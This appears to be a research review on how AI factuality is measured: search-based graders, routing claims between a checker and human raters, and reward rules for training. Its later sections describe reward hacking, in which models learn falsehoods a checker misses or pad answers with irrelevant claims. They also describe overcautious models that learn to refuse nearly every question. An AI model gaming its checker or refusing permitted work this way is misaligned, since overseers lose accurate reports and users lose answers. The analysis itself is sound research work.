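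Search helps evaluators judge outdated answers when newer pages are available. On FreshQA, a set of questions about recent events, GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-3.5's answers. Without search, 70% of its verdicts matched those of a grader that had the reference answers, compared with 91% with SAGE.

### Agreement with people who may be wrong

Researchers usually validate an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with people's, so errors in the human verdicts distort the result. Zhao and colleagues hired three university students and trained them for 40 minutes. The students all agreed on 685 of the 786 claims, and the majority verdict settled the other 101. The researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements and attributed 24% to annotators' mistakes. Most of the rest came from ambiguous wording or different standards of strictness. For example, one claim called *City of Men* a TV series, but there is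 also a film with that name.

An evaluator that disagrees with the majority on such a claim isn't necessarily wrong. The students could also have all missed the same page, in which case an evaluator that found it would get a lower agreement score.

The graduate researchers in the SAGE study had an easier task, because they saw the dataset's reference answer beside the one they were judging. They could look things up, but the reference answer was their main standard. All three gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time. SAGE's high scores therefore show that it can often find a known answer by searching, but not that it can match careful people who start without a reference answer.

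At least one of the SAGE errors listed in the paper appears to be a correct verdict. The model was asked which star of the TV show *Roseanne* appeared in the film *Scream 2*, and it answered Sarah Michelle Gellar. SAGE found that the right answer was Laurie Metcalf and marked the model's answer false, and the evidence in the paper supports that verdict.

Correct answers can also become outdated. In 2025, SAGE judged answers to the question of where that year's EMNLP, a language-technology conference, would take place. It found the right location, Suzhou in China, and rejected outdated answers. The 2026 conference is in Hungary, so a developer who reused the 2025 reference label would mark an up-to-date evaluator wrong.

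Some researchers validate one evaluator against another. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in a SAFE-style evaluator to save money. The modified evaluator's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. This is useful evidence that the cheaper version gives similar totals. But longer answers contain more claims of both kinds, which raises the correlations even if the two evaluators reject different claims.

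### Error rates in developers' reports

Developers use search-enabled graders to measure their own models. The news site Aigazine summarises the results in the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks. OpenAI used a grading model with web access on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
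|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These models are no longer current. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a later system card, covers the models that ChatGPT users received in August 2026.

A rate of 0.8% sounds negligible, but a long answer gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If each of 35 claims independently has a 0.8% chance of being incorrect, the chance of at least one incorrect claim is

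$$1 - 0.992^{35} \approx 0.25.$$

Real errors cluster on obscure subjects, so many long answers would contain none and some would contain several.

When errors are this rare, the grader's own mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate. If it wrongly rejected 1 in 200 true claims, false alarms would account for about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Errors it missed would lower the rate. Comparisons between models are safer if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on each. But if a newer model's errors are more plausible, the grader may miss more of them, and the measured rate would fall even if the model were no more accurate.

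Overall agreement with people on a random sample is also a poor test of such a grader when few claims are false. If 0.8% of claims are false, 1,000 random claims contain about 8 false ones, and a grader that accepted everything would agree with perfectly accurate raters 99.2% of the time while catching no errors. The developer therefore needs to report both the share of rejected claims that are false and the share of known errors that the grader catches. Planting errors, as Findeis and colleagues did, is a simple way to estimate the second share, though a grader may spot planted errors more easily than a model's own.

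## Dividing claims between an automatic checker and human raters

An automatic evaluator is cheap enough to run on every claim in a long answer, but it makes some mistakes that a person would not. A developer can therefore accept its verdict on most claims and pay raters to judge the ones it is likely to get wrong. This works only if the developer can identify those claims in advance and the raters judge them better than the evaluator does. Jain and colleagues tested both conditions at Google DeepMind, along with ten versions of what to show raters who judge these claims.

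### A checker that runs fifty times

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The study used single sentences because reliable labels are easier to get for a sentence than for a whole answer. This also made the raters' task easier than finding an error somewhere in a long answer, since the tool showed them which sentence to examine.

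The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained further on human-written fact-checks. Like SAFE, it split a sentence into claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with badly formatted output, which left about 33. The checker's final verdict was the one most of these runs gave, and its *confidence* was the share of runs that gave it. If 20 of 33 runs labelled a sentence accurate and 13 inaccurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61.

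Repeated runs of one model are not independent checks. If every run finds the same AI-written blog about the stationmaster's bees, all 33 runs accept the claim and the confidence is 1. On these sentences, though, higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

Single Prolific raters working without AI help matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority verdict matched 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix). Both majority figures are below the checker's 87.7%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain from voting was much smaller, which suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

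### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers then combined the two sets of verdicts by *routing* on confidence. They accepted the checker's verdict where its confidence was above a threshold and used the raters' majority verdict everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.62, raters decided 280 sentences, or about 15%. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Checker's confidence | Sentences | Checker right | Raters' majority right | Right after routing |
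|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.3%) | Not used | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain depends on how many sentences go to people and how much better people are at judging them:

$$280 \times (0.713 - 0.605) \approx 30.$$

Thirty more correct verdicts out of 1,918 is an improvement of 1.6 percentage points. Although the raters were worse than the checker overall, they improved the result because they judged only the sentences on which they were better.

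Routing also makes good use of a rater's time. The 280 sentences are 15% of the total but contain about 111 of the checker's 236 mistakes, or 47%. In an answer with 35 sentences, a rater would receive about five, fewer than the seven they might have time to check.

The other 125 mistakes are in sentences that no rater sees, because the checker gave the wrong verdict with high confidence. Sending more sentences to these raters would not fix them. Where the checker's confidence was high, it was more accurate than any group of raters, and routing stopped helping once the confidence threshold reached about 0.74. To find high-confidence mistakes, a developer would have to give a random sample of the accepted sentences to better raters, such as the specialists who supplied the reference labels. At these rates, about 8 of every 100 accepted verdicts would be wrong.

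### Ten ways to present the checker's work

The checker was wrong on about 40% of the 280 sentences, so showing its output to raters might not help. Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups of Prolific raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output.

All raters, including the unaided group, could research online, so the experiment compares raters who receive evidence with raters who have to look for it. It doesn't show how raters would perform without search.

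The *search results* were the checker's queries and the pages they returned, with a short extract from each. The *quoted evidence* was the extracts the checker chose as most relevant, copied word for word, with links. Some groups also saw the checker's verdicts, or its reasoning about how the evidence related to each claim. A "debate" version showed two complete fact-checks, one that found the sentence accurate and one that found it inaccurate. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

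| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

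The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them, even though the tool warned in several places that the information could be misleading. They did much better than unaided raters when the checker was right and much worse when it was wrong. Adding the checker's confidence did not prevent over-reliance, and raters who saw only the overall verdict and the confidence also over-relied. Si and colleagues found the same problem with ChatGPT's explanations.

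Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only aid that improved accuracy where the checker was right and did not reduce it where the checker was wrong. With one rater per sentence, the percentages above imply the following sentence counts.

| What raters saw | Checker's mistakes corrected (of 111) | Correct verdicts overturned (of 169) | Net gain over the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 68 | 49 | 19 |
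| Search results and quoted evidence | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Quoted evidence helped almost entirely by stopping raters from overturning the checker's correct verdicts. With it, they corrected only about three more of the checker's mistakes, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives developers little reason to expect that quoted evidence will reveal errors the checker missed.

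Raters who were given only the search results took longest over each sentence, so they probably read the results, although the paper suggests they may have ignored them. Another explanation is that the results were much like what raters would have found themselves, and that the useful work was picking out the few sentences that mattered.

Some caution about the 73.3% is in order. If evidence made no difference, a gap this large from the unaided group would appear by chance about 2.3% of the time. The researchers compared nine aids with that group, however, and if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be

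$$1 - 0.977^9 \approx 0.19,$$

treating the comparisons as independent. Evidence was also not significantly better than showing the reasoning and verdicts as well.

The paper gives the unaided group's accuracy as 67.3% in the text but 69.3% in a figure caption. The correct value is probably 67.3%, because the weighted average of 71.3% and 61.5% is 67.4%. If 69.3% were correct, the gain from evidence would be 4 points instead of 6.

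### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

These groups were too small to supply a reliable majority vote on each sentence. Jain and colleagues therefore reran the evidence version, opening it to all previous participants. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Routing with these majority verdicts reached 91.3% on the full set, the highest figure in the paper.

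The paper compares this with the 89.3% from the first round and attributes the two-point difference to evidence. But the raters' experience also differed between rounds, because the first raters were new to the task and the later group included people who had already done it.

A third round separated them. Groups averaging 471 people from the same pool, now more experienced, rated the whole set at about the same time with different aids. Unaided single raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. These were the majority-vote results after routing at 0.62.

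| What raters saw | Accuracy after routing |
|---|---|
| No aid | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of these and the checker's confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now added an insignificant 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. On the 280 hard sentences, single raters who saw everything, including the checker's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw nothing (74.1%). Practice probably accounts for much of the gain in the 91.3% run too, since experienced raters without any aid did almost as well on the hard sentences as that run's single raters.

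The improvement credited to practice may have several causes. Some of these raters had also worked on other factuality tasks, and weaker raters may have stopped coming back. Third-round groups averaged 13 sentences an hour, about half the pace of the first round, although three of the four had an aid to read. More time per sentence may explain part of the improvement.

An aid that helps new raters may no longer help them a few weeks later. If a developer tests the aid only once, on new raters, and then keeps it in the tool, it could reduce the accuracy of the best raters.

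### Paying for accuracy

If raters over-rely on the checker because thinking for themselves is tiring, higher pay might make them more careful. In another experiment, raters received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

The bonus made little difference to overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. Unaided raters went from 67.3% to 68.9% and raters with evidence from 73.3% to 72.4%, but neither change was significant. Unaided raters improved from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the checker got wrong, though this only just reached significance.

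The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the checker. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on claims it got wrong than unaided raters with the same bonus. Showing raters only the evidence seems to work better and costs nothing.

The bonus also slowed raters down, with or without an aid. Because the aided bonus groups worked a week after the others, small differences between them may be due to timing.

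### One rater or several for each hard sentence

Sending the third round's sentences to a single unaided rater raised accuracy to 89.7%, from 87.7% for the checker alone. A majority vote of about 3.6 raters raised it to 90.3%, so most of the benefit came from the first rater.

Suppose five sentences from a 35-sentence answer go to human raters. One rater, checking 13 sentences an hour at $50 an hour, costs about $19 and adds an average of 0.7 correct verdicts per answer. Using 3.6 raters costs about $69 and adds another 0.2. Unless mistakes have very serious consequences, the developer would do better to spend the extra $50 on checking more answers.

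The confidence score also costs money. If each run costs a cent, roughly SAFE's price per claim, 50 runs on each of 35 sentences cost $17.50, nearly as much as the rater. The paper does not test whether ten runs would identify the hard sentences nearly as well as 50.

### What counts as accurate

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for true and false sentences, so these figures don't show how many false sentences the checker or the raters caught.

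The analysis also counted "unsupported", which raters could choose when they found no evidence, as "inaccurate". A rater who honestly reported finding nothing about a true but obscure detail was therefore counted as wrong.

The instructions defined a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. By that definition, the claim about the stationmaster's bees is accurate, because no source contradicts it. Raters could also label a claim "unsupported", and the paper doesn't explain how they were to choose between that label and "accurate". The study therefore can't show whether searching leads raters to approve plausible claims that no source supports.

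### Later attempts with a separate test set

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. A threshold chosen this way tends to look better than it would on new sentences. This is less worrying because a range of thresholds beat the checker alone, and the best values in the third round were again between 0.62 and 0.70 for unaided raters and those with evidence. But that round used new ratings of the same sentences, so it doesn't test the threshold on new material. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate set of sentences for choosing the threshold.

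Rishub Jain, who co-led the original study, later led two projects that fixed this problem. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 40% of its questions to set the thresholds and the other 60% to test them. Its closest match to fact-checking was FACTS Search, a set of questions that people normally answer by searching the web. The match is not exact, because people and the model answered these questions instead of judging claims.

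On the 180 FACTS Search questions in the test, GPT-5-mini was right 86.7% of the time, the majority answer from unaided participants 69.4%, and routing 88.3%. Routing's gain over GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points, as in the original study, but here that amounts to three questions. Across 952 test questions on many kinds of task, the best routing method gained 0.4 points, and Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. Participants could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may have come partly from a model.

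They also tested showing participants the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. On the 20 FACTS Search questions in this group, the accuracy of individual participants rose from 31.7% to 36.7%, but the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 45% to 30%, the same as the model's. With only 20 questions, this may be noise. But we would expect the same pattern if the suggestions led participants to make the same mistakes, since a majority vote can't correct an error most voters share.

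The second project was much bigger and its results were worse. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including 300 FACTS Search questions. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

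Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the items, and majority votes of unaided raters were right on 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer when either had one, would have reached 78.0%. But it was hard to know which answer to pick. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect Sonnet answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 68%.

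Routing also needs two sources that are each right where the other is wrong. Shi and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B on 240 FACTS Search questions. The model was right on 7.9% of them and people on 80.4%. A perfect router would have reached only 81.7%, because the model was right and people were wrong on just three questions, so here it makes sense to send everything to people. The DeepMind checker suited routing better because it was strong overall and confidence identified a set of sentences on which people were clearly better.

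Questions might be divided between people and the model by type instead of by confidence. Xu and colleagues found that the 12 FACTS Search questions that people got right and the model got wrong each needed only one simple lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. People tended to fail on questions that chained several facts together. Shi and colleagues then had a model route questions by written rules based on these findings. On FACTS Search, this scored 4.2 points lower than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rules sent people many questions that needed a chain of searches, which people had tended to get wrong, so this wasn't a fair test of the pattern Xu and colleagues found.

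### More warnings about showing answers

Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, in random order. On FACTS Search, these raters' majority votes were 26.3 points less accurate than those of unaided raters. Sonnet had produced the candidates without searching the web, so many of them were probably wrong.

The researchers don't know which raters searched, but unaided raters were right on about 80% of such questions, so they had presumably looked many of them up. Seeing the candidates may have led some raters to think they didn't need to search. Across all tasks, the majority answer from unaided raters was right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% when raters saw the candidates.

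These comparisons are weaker evidence than the DeepMind experiments on similar points, because Shi and colleagues collected the aided and unaided ratings in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. The two groups may have differed in skill, although the difference would have to be large to explain a gap of 26 points.

Their unaided group also included ratings left over from before they built their rating tool, so it had 7.26 ratings per FACTS Search question, compared with about 3.15 in the aided groups. If raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of seven is right 93% of the time. The extra votes made the unaided group look better and reversed the apparent effect of the aids until the researchers removed the old ratings. Other developers could run into the same problem, which Jain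 and colleagues avoided by capping the number of ratings per sentence when they compared majorities.

A developer who wants to route claims should therefore set the threshold on labelled claims kept out of the final test, and compare groups with equal numbers of votes. The developer should also reset the threshold whenever the checker changes or the raters improve, because either can change which claims people judge better than the checker does.

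## Turning claim verdicts into a reward

Checking a long answer produces dozens of verdicts, but training needs one number per answer, the reward. The developer must choose a rule for combining the verdicts, whether they come from raters, an automatic evaluator or both. The rule determines how many true claims make up for a false one, and training pushes the model towards the answers that score highest.

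### Two answers under four rules

Suppose answer A contains 10 claims, all true, and answer B contains 35, of which 32 are true. Assume for now that every verdict is correct. The FActScore formula, which is the share of claims that are supported, gives A 1.00 and B 0.91, so A scores higher even though B contains more than three times as many true claims.

The developer could instead give a point for each true claim and subtract a penalty for each false one. With a penalty of 3, A scores 10 and B scores $32 - 3 \times 3 = 23$. B stays ahead unless the penalty exceeds about 7.3.

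Another rule, *F1 at K*, combines the share supported with a measure of how much the answer contains. The developer picks a number $K$ of supported claims that a full answer should have. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, define it as follows for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

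$P$ is precision and $R_K$ is recall. With $K = 32$, answer A has perfect precision but a recall of 10/32, so it scores 0.48. Answer B has full recall and a precision of 0.91, so it scores 0.96.

The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 if the checker finds no error anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | When one more claim raises the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
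| Share supported | 1.00 | 0.91 | Its chance of being true is above the answer's current share |
| One point per true claim, minus 3 per false one | 10 | 23 | Its chance of being true is above 75% |
| F1 at 32 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Its chance of being true is above half the current score, until 32 claims are supported |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | Never |

The last column shows the behavior each rule encourages. When an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the F1 formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so adding a claim with probability $p$ of being true raises the expected score if $p > S/(T+K)$. For answer A, that threshold is 10/42, or 24%, so the model would gain by adding a guess with only a 25% chance of being true.

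Rewarding the share of claims supported has the opposite effect. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they grew from 100 to 500 words. If the long versions are the short ones with 400 words added, the measured accuracies imply that the added text is about 89.5% accurate. A model trained on the share supported would learn to leave that text out, while one trained on F1 would learn to include it. With a penalty per false claim, the developer can set how accurate added text must be to increase the reward. A penalty of 3 would favor keeping the extra text, and a penalty of 9 would favor removing it.

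The choice of $K$ can change which answer scores higher. At $K = 10$, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.96, but at $K = 11$, A drops to 0.95 and ranks below B. Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the models in the comparison shifted the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1. Using a single $K$ also means scoring a question that needs three facts the same way as one that needs thirty.

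### Asking for an overall preference

A developer can avoid formulas by showing raters the evidence for each claim and asking which answer they prefer, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. Raters can consider things the formulas leave out, such as whether an error is dangerous or a true claim is irrelevant to the question.

The weakness appears when the developer trains a reward model on these choices. An ordinary reward model receives only the question and the answer, without the evidence the rater saw. It can't look up a new claim, so it has to predict from the text alone whether a rater with evidence would have objected.

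*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a related reward, a language model's rating of each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. Training Qwen3-8B on these ratings raised the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. The language model that gave the ratings was not trained on preferences from raters who had seen evidence, and one trained that way might have worked better.

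In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared an overall preference with scores built from parts of the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, each with a list of points a good answer should cover. A language model without search judged whether each sentence was correct and necessary.

| Reward | Points covered | Sentences both correct and necessary | Length relative to the original model | Comparisons won against the original model |
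|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Points covered only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| F1 of coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Rewarding coverage alone produced long, padded answers. An overall preference prevented this but barely raised precision, while the combined score improved both coverage and precision. Ryu and colleagues also tried a simple average of the two. It gave slightly higher precision (55.3%) but much lower coverage (26.2%), because an average lets a high value on one make up for a low value on the other more than the F1 formula does.

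### FactAlign doubled the number of claims

FactAlign, Huang and Chen's 2024 method, was an early attempt to train on F1 at K. Its Wikipedia-based evaluator scored the model's own answers. An answer counted as good if its F1 at 100 was above 0.75, and a sentence only if all its claims were supported. Training made the good answers and sentences more likely and the others less likely. Huang and Chen repeated this three times with new answers and mixed in general preference data to keep the model helpful.

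| | Gemma 2B before | Gemma 2B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at 100 | 61.7 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Claims per answer | 66.8 | 135.1 | 121.5 | 132.6 |
| Share supported | 77.4% | 79.6% | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 10 | 4.41 | 5.70 | 7.38 | 7.44 |

Gemma's large gain came mostly from writing more. By the table's averages, its unsupported claims rose from about 15 to about 28 per answer, even though the share of claims that were supported improved slightly. A rater looking for errors would have had twice as much text to check and nearly twice as many errors to find. Llama's unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29. Its answers already had close to 100 supported claims, and beyond that number the rule rewards only precision. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so ordinary answers would probably be shorter.

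Amatya and colleagues retested the released Llama version and found a smaller but cleaner improvement. Supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported claims fell by 19%, while the total number of claims stayed at about 46. When they trained Gemma themselves without the general preference data, its F1 fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen had also found that the gain disappeared without this data, because the model often became repetitive.

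### Checking answers during training

FactAlign labelled a batch of answers, trained on it and then labelled another. In online reinforcement learning, the checker instead scores each new answer as the model learns. Checking used to be too slow for this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rebuilt VeriScore to run its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward for an answer is

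$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J.$$

The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the last two terms count.

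They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often the new answers beat the original model's, so a win rate below 50% means the answers became less helpful.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
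| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model's reward uses the share of claims that are supported and the answer's relevance. The share of the model's claims that were supported rose by 23.1 percentage points, the model made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers.

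Training on the share of supported claims alone did not produce short answers here, although the simple version of the rule predicts it would. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives an answer with one true claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with ten true claims 0.91. The model could also raise its score by adding true statements of little relevance. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes is, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

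Automatic judges produced every number in the table, and the researchers did no human validation. But they used different models for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect one checker's quirks. Other training methods include similar safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* describes detail and relevance terms as protection against overly short answers, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference score and a length penalty.

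### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues used the all-or-nothing rule. Before training, they searched Google for pages relevant to each question and stored them. During training, a language model compared each whole answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction. They trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with a version rewarded for the share of its claims that were supported.

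| | Original model | Share supported | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing model averaged 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, but its correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its incorrect claims therefore dropped from about 21 to 5. For a rater, this is much better than Gemma's result with FactAlign, because there is less to check and far less of it is wrong.

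The researchers argue that partial credit encourages vague, trivially true statements, whereas an all-or-nothing reward does not reward padding. But longer answers are less likely to earn an all-or-nothing reward. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 82% of the time, and one with 35 claims only 49%. To limit the resulting pressure toward short answers, the training penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original. When that penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the stability in the last row is partly by design.

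This reward also gives full credit to any claim that no stored passage contradicts, even if none supports it. For example, the claim that the Forth Bridge's first stationmaster kept bees would earn full reward. The model also improved on the separate biography test, which counted claims as correct only if retrieved text supported them, so it had not simply switched to details that nobody could check. This result is less reassuring for subjects with less text to retrieve.

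### When a model learns to refuse

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. The all-or-nothing model declined 55% of the short questions in a set called PopQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it did as well as the original model, so it had lost little knowledge.

The outcome depends on how much a refusal is worth. KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

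$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

on average, which beats 1 only if $p$ is above two-thirds. On hard questions, refusing is nearly always better.

In four training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. It refused almost none when researchers first trained it on example answers and used the learning rate from the original paper. The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 hard questions, compared with 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out refusals. Developers should therefore report correct answers as a share of all questions asked.

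Training with another method, FAITH, shortened biographies from 274 words to 3, mostly because the training examples were short answers. FAITH still had the highest average precision of the methods tested on biographies.

### The gains often fail to reproduce

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods, including FactAlign and the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the resulting models on the same questions. None of the models was substantially more factual than the original. Apart from FAITH, which produced very short answers, the only method with a significant gain was the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which improved F1 by 0.017 on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed.

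This is weaker evidence against that method than it sounds, because Amatya and colleagues trained it for about a tenth of the original steps, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and trained each method only once. They acknowledge that their run can't rule out the published gains. The results show that a developer shouldn't expect those gains from a scaled-down version of the method.

They also found that irrelevant claims inflate the scores. About two-fifths of the long answers contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant to the question, and removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rose with the number of these claims even with the relevance term included. The evidence source had a larger effect. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the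 ranking of the methods.

### How training finds the checker's blind spots

So far the worked examples have assumed that every verdict is correct. Now suppose that the checker passes 90% of true claims, 10% of falsehoods that are easy to refute and 70% of falsehoods that are hard to search for. These numbers are illustrative. If B's three false claims are easy to refute, its expected share of supported claims is

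$$\frac{32 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.1}{35} \approx 0.83.$$

If the three are hard to search for instead, it becomes

$$\frac{32 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.7}{35} \approx 0.88.$$

The measured score rises by five points, while the true share stays at 0.91. Replacing the three falsehoods with true claims would have raised the score to 0.90, so swapping one kind of falsehood for the other earns three-quarters of the reward for fixing the errors. Swapping is also easier, because the model doesn't need to know any more facts.

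This can happen without the model intending to deceive. In the training methods described above, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers contain three errors each, the above-average ones will tend to be those whose errors the checker missed. The model then becomes more likely to make errors of that kind, much as GopherCite could learn to pick quotations that raters found convincing.

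The other rules have the same weakness. B's F1 at 32 rises from about 0.87 to 0.92. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the chance that all three falsehoods pass rises from one in a thousand ($0.1^3$) to about one in three ($0.7^3$). So the all-or-nothing rule, which punishes detected errors most harshly, also gives the largest relative advantage to errors the checker can't detect.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a setting where an exact checker was available for comparison. Training against the exact checker raised a model's true score from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. Training against a checker that was too lenient raised the measured score to 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. With a checker that was lenient in a different way, the measured score was 0.974 and the true score 0.692. Another kind of flaw did no harm, and the paper concludes that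 training exploits leniency only towards behaviour the model can produce. Language models can certainly produce plausible details about obscure subjects.

That paper did not study long answers checked against the web, and there seems to be no direct evidence yet that models writing such answers have learned to make false claims that pass the check. The documented failures involve true but irrelevant claims, vague claims, short answers and refusals. These are easier to notice because researchers can count words and refusals, but to find a false claim that passed, they have to check it again by a better method.

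The closest test is an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of whom checked 300 claims from the original model and the five trained ones. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The 97% is encouraging, but it is based on only about 25 accepted claims per model, and training had changed most of these models little. The audit can't show whether that accuracy would hold after longer training against the same checker.

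These calculations also affect the choice of checker. *EAVer* (2026) recommends that developers choosing between two checkers with similar overall scores prefer the one that accepts unsupported claims less often. In the example, lowering the pass rate for hard falsehoods from 70% to 40% halves what the model gains by swapping one kind of falsehood for the other, while raising the pass rate for true claims from 90% to 95% doesn't change that gain.

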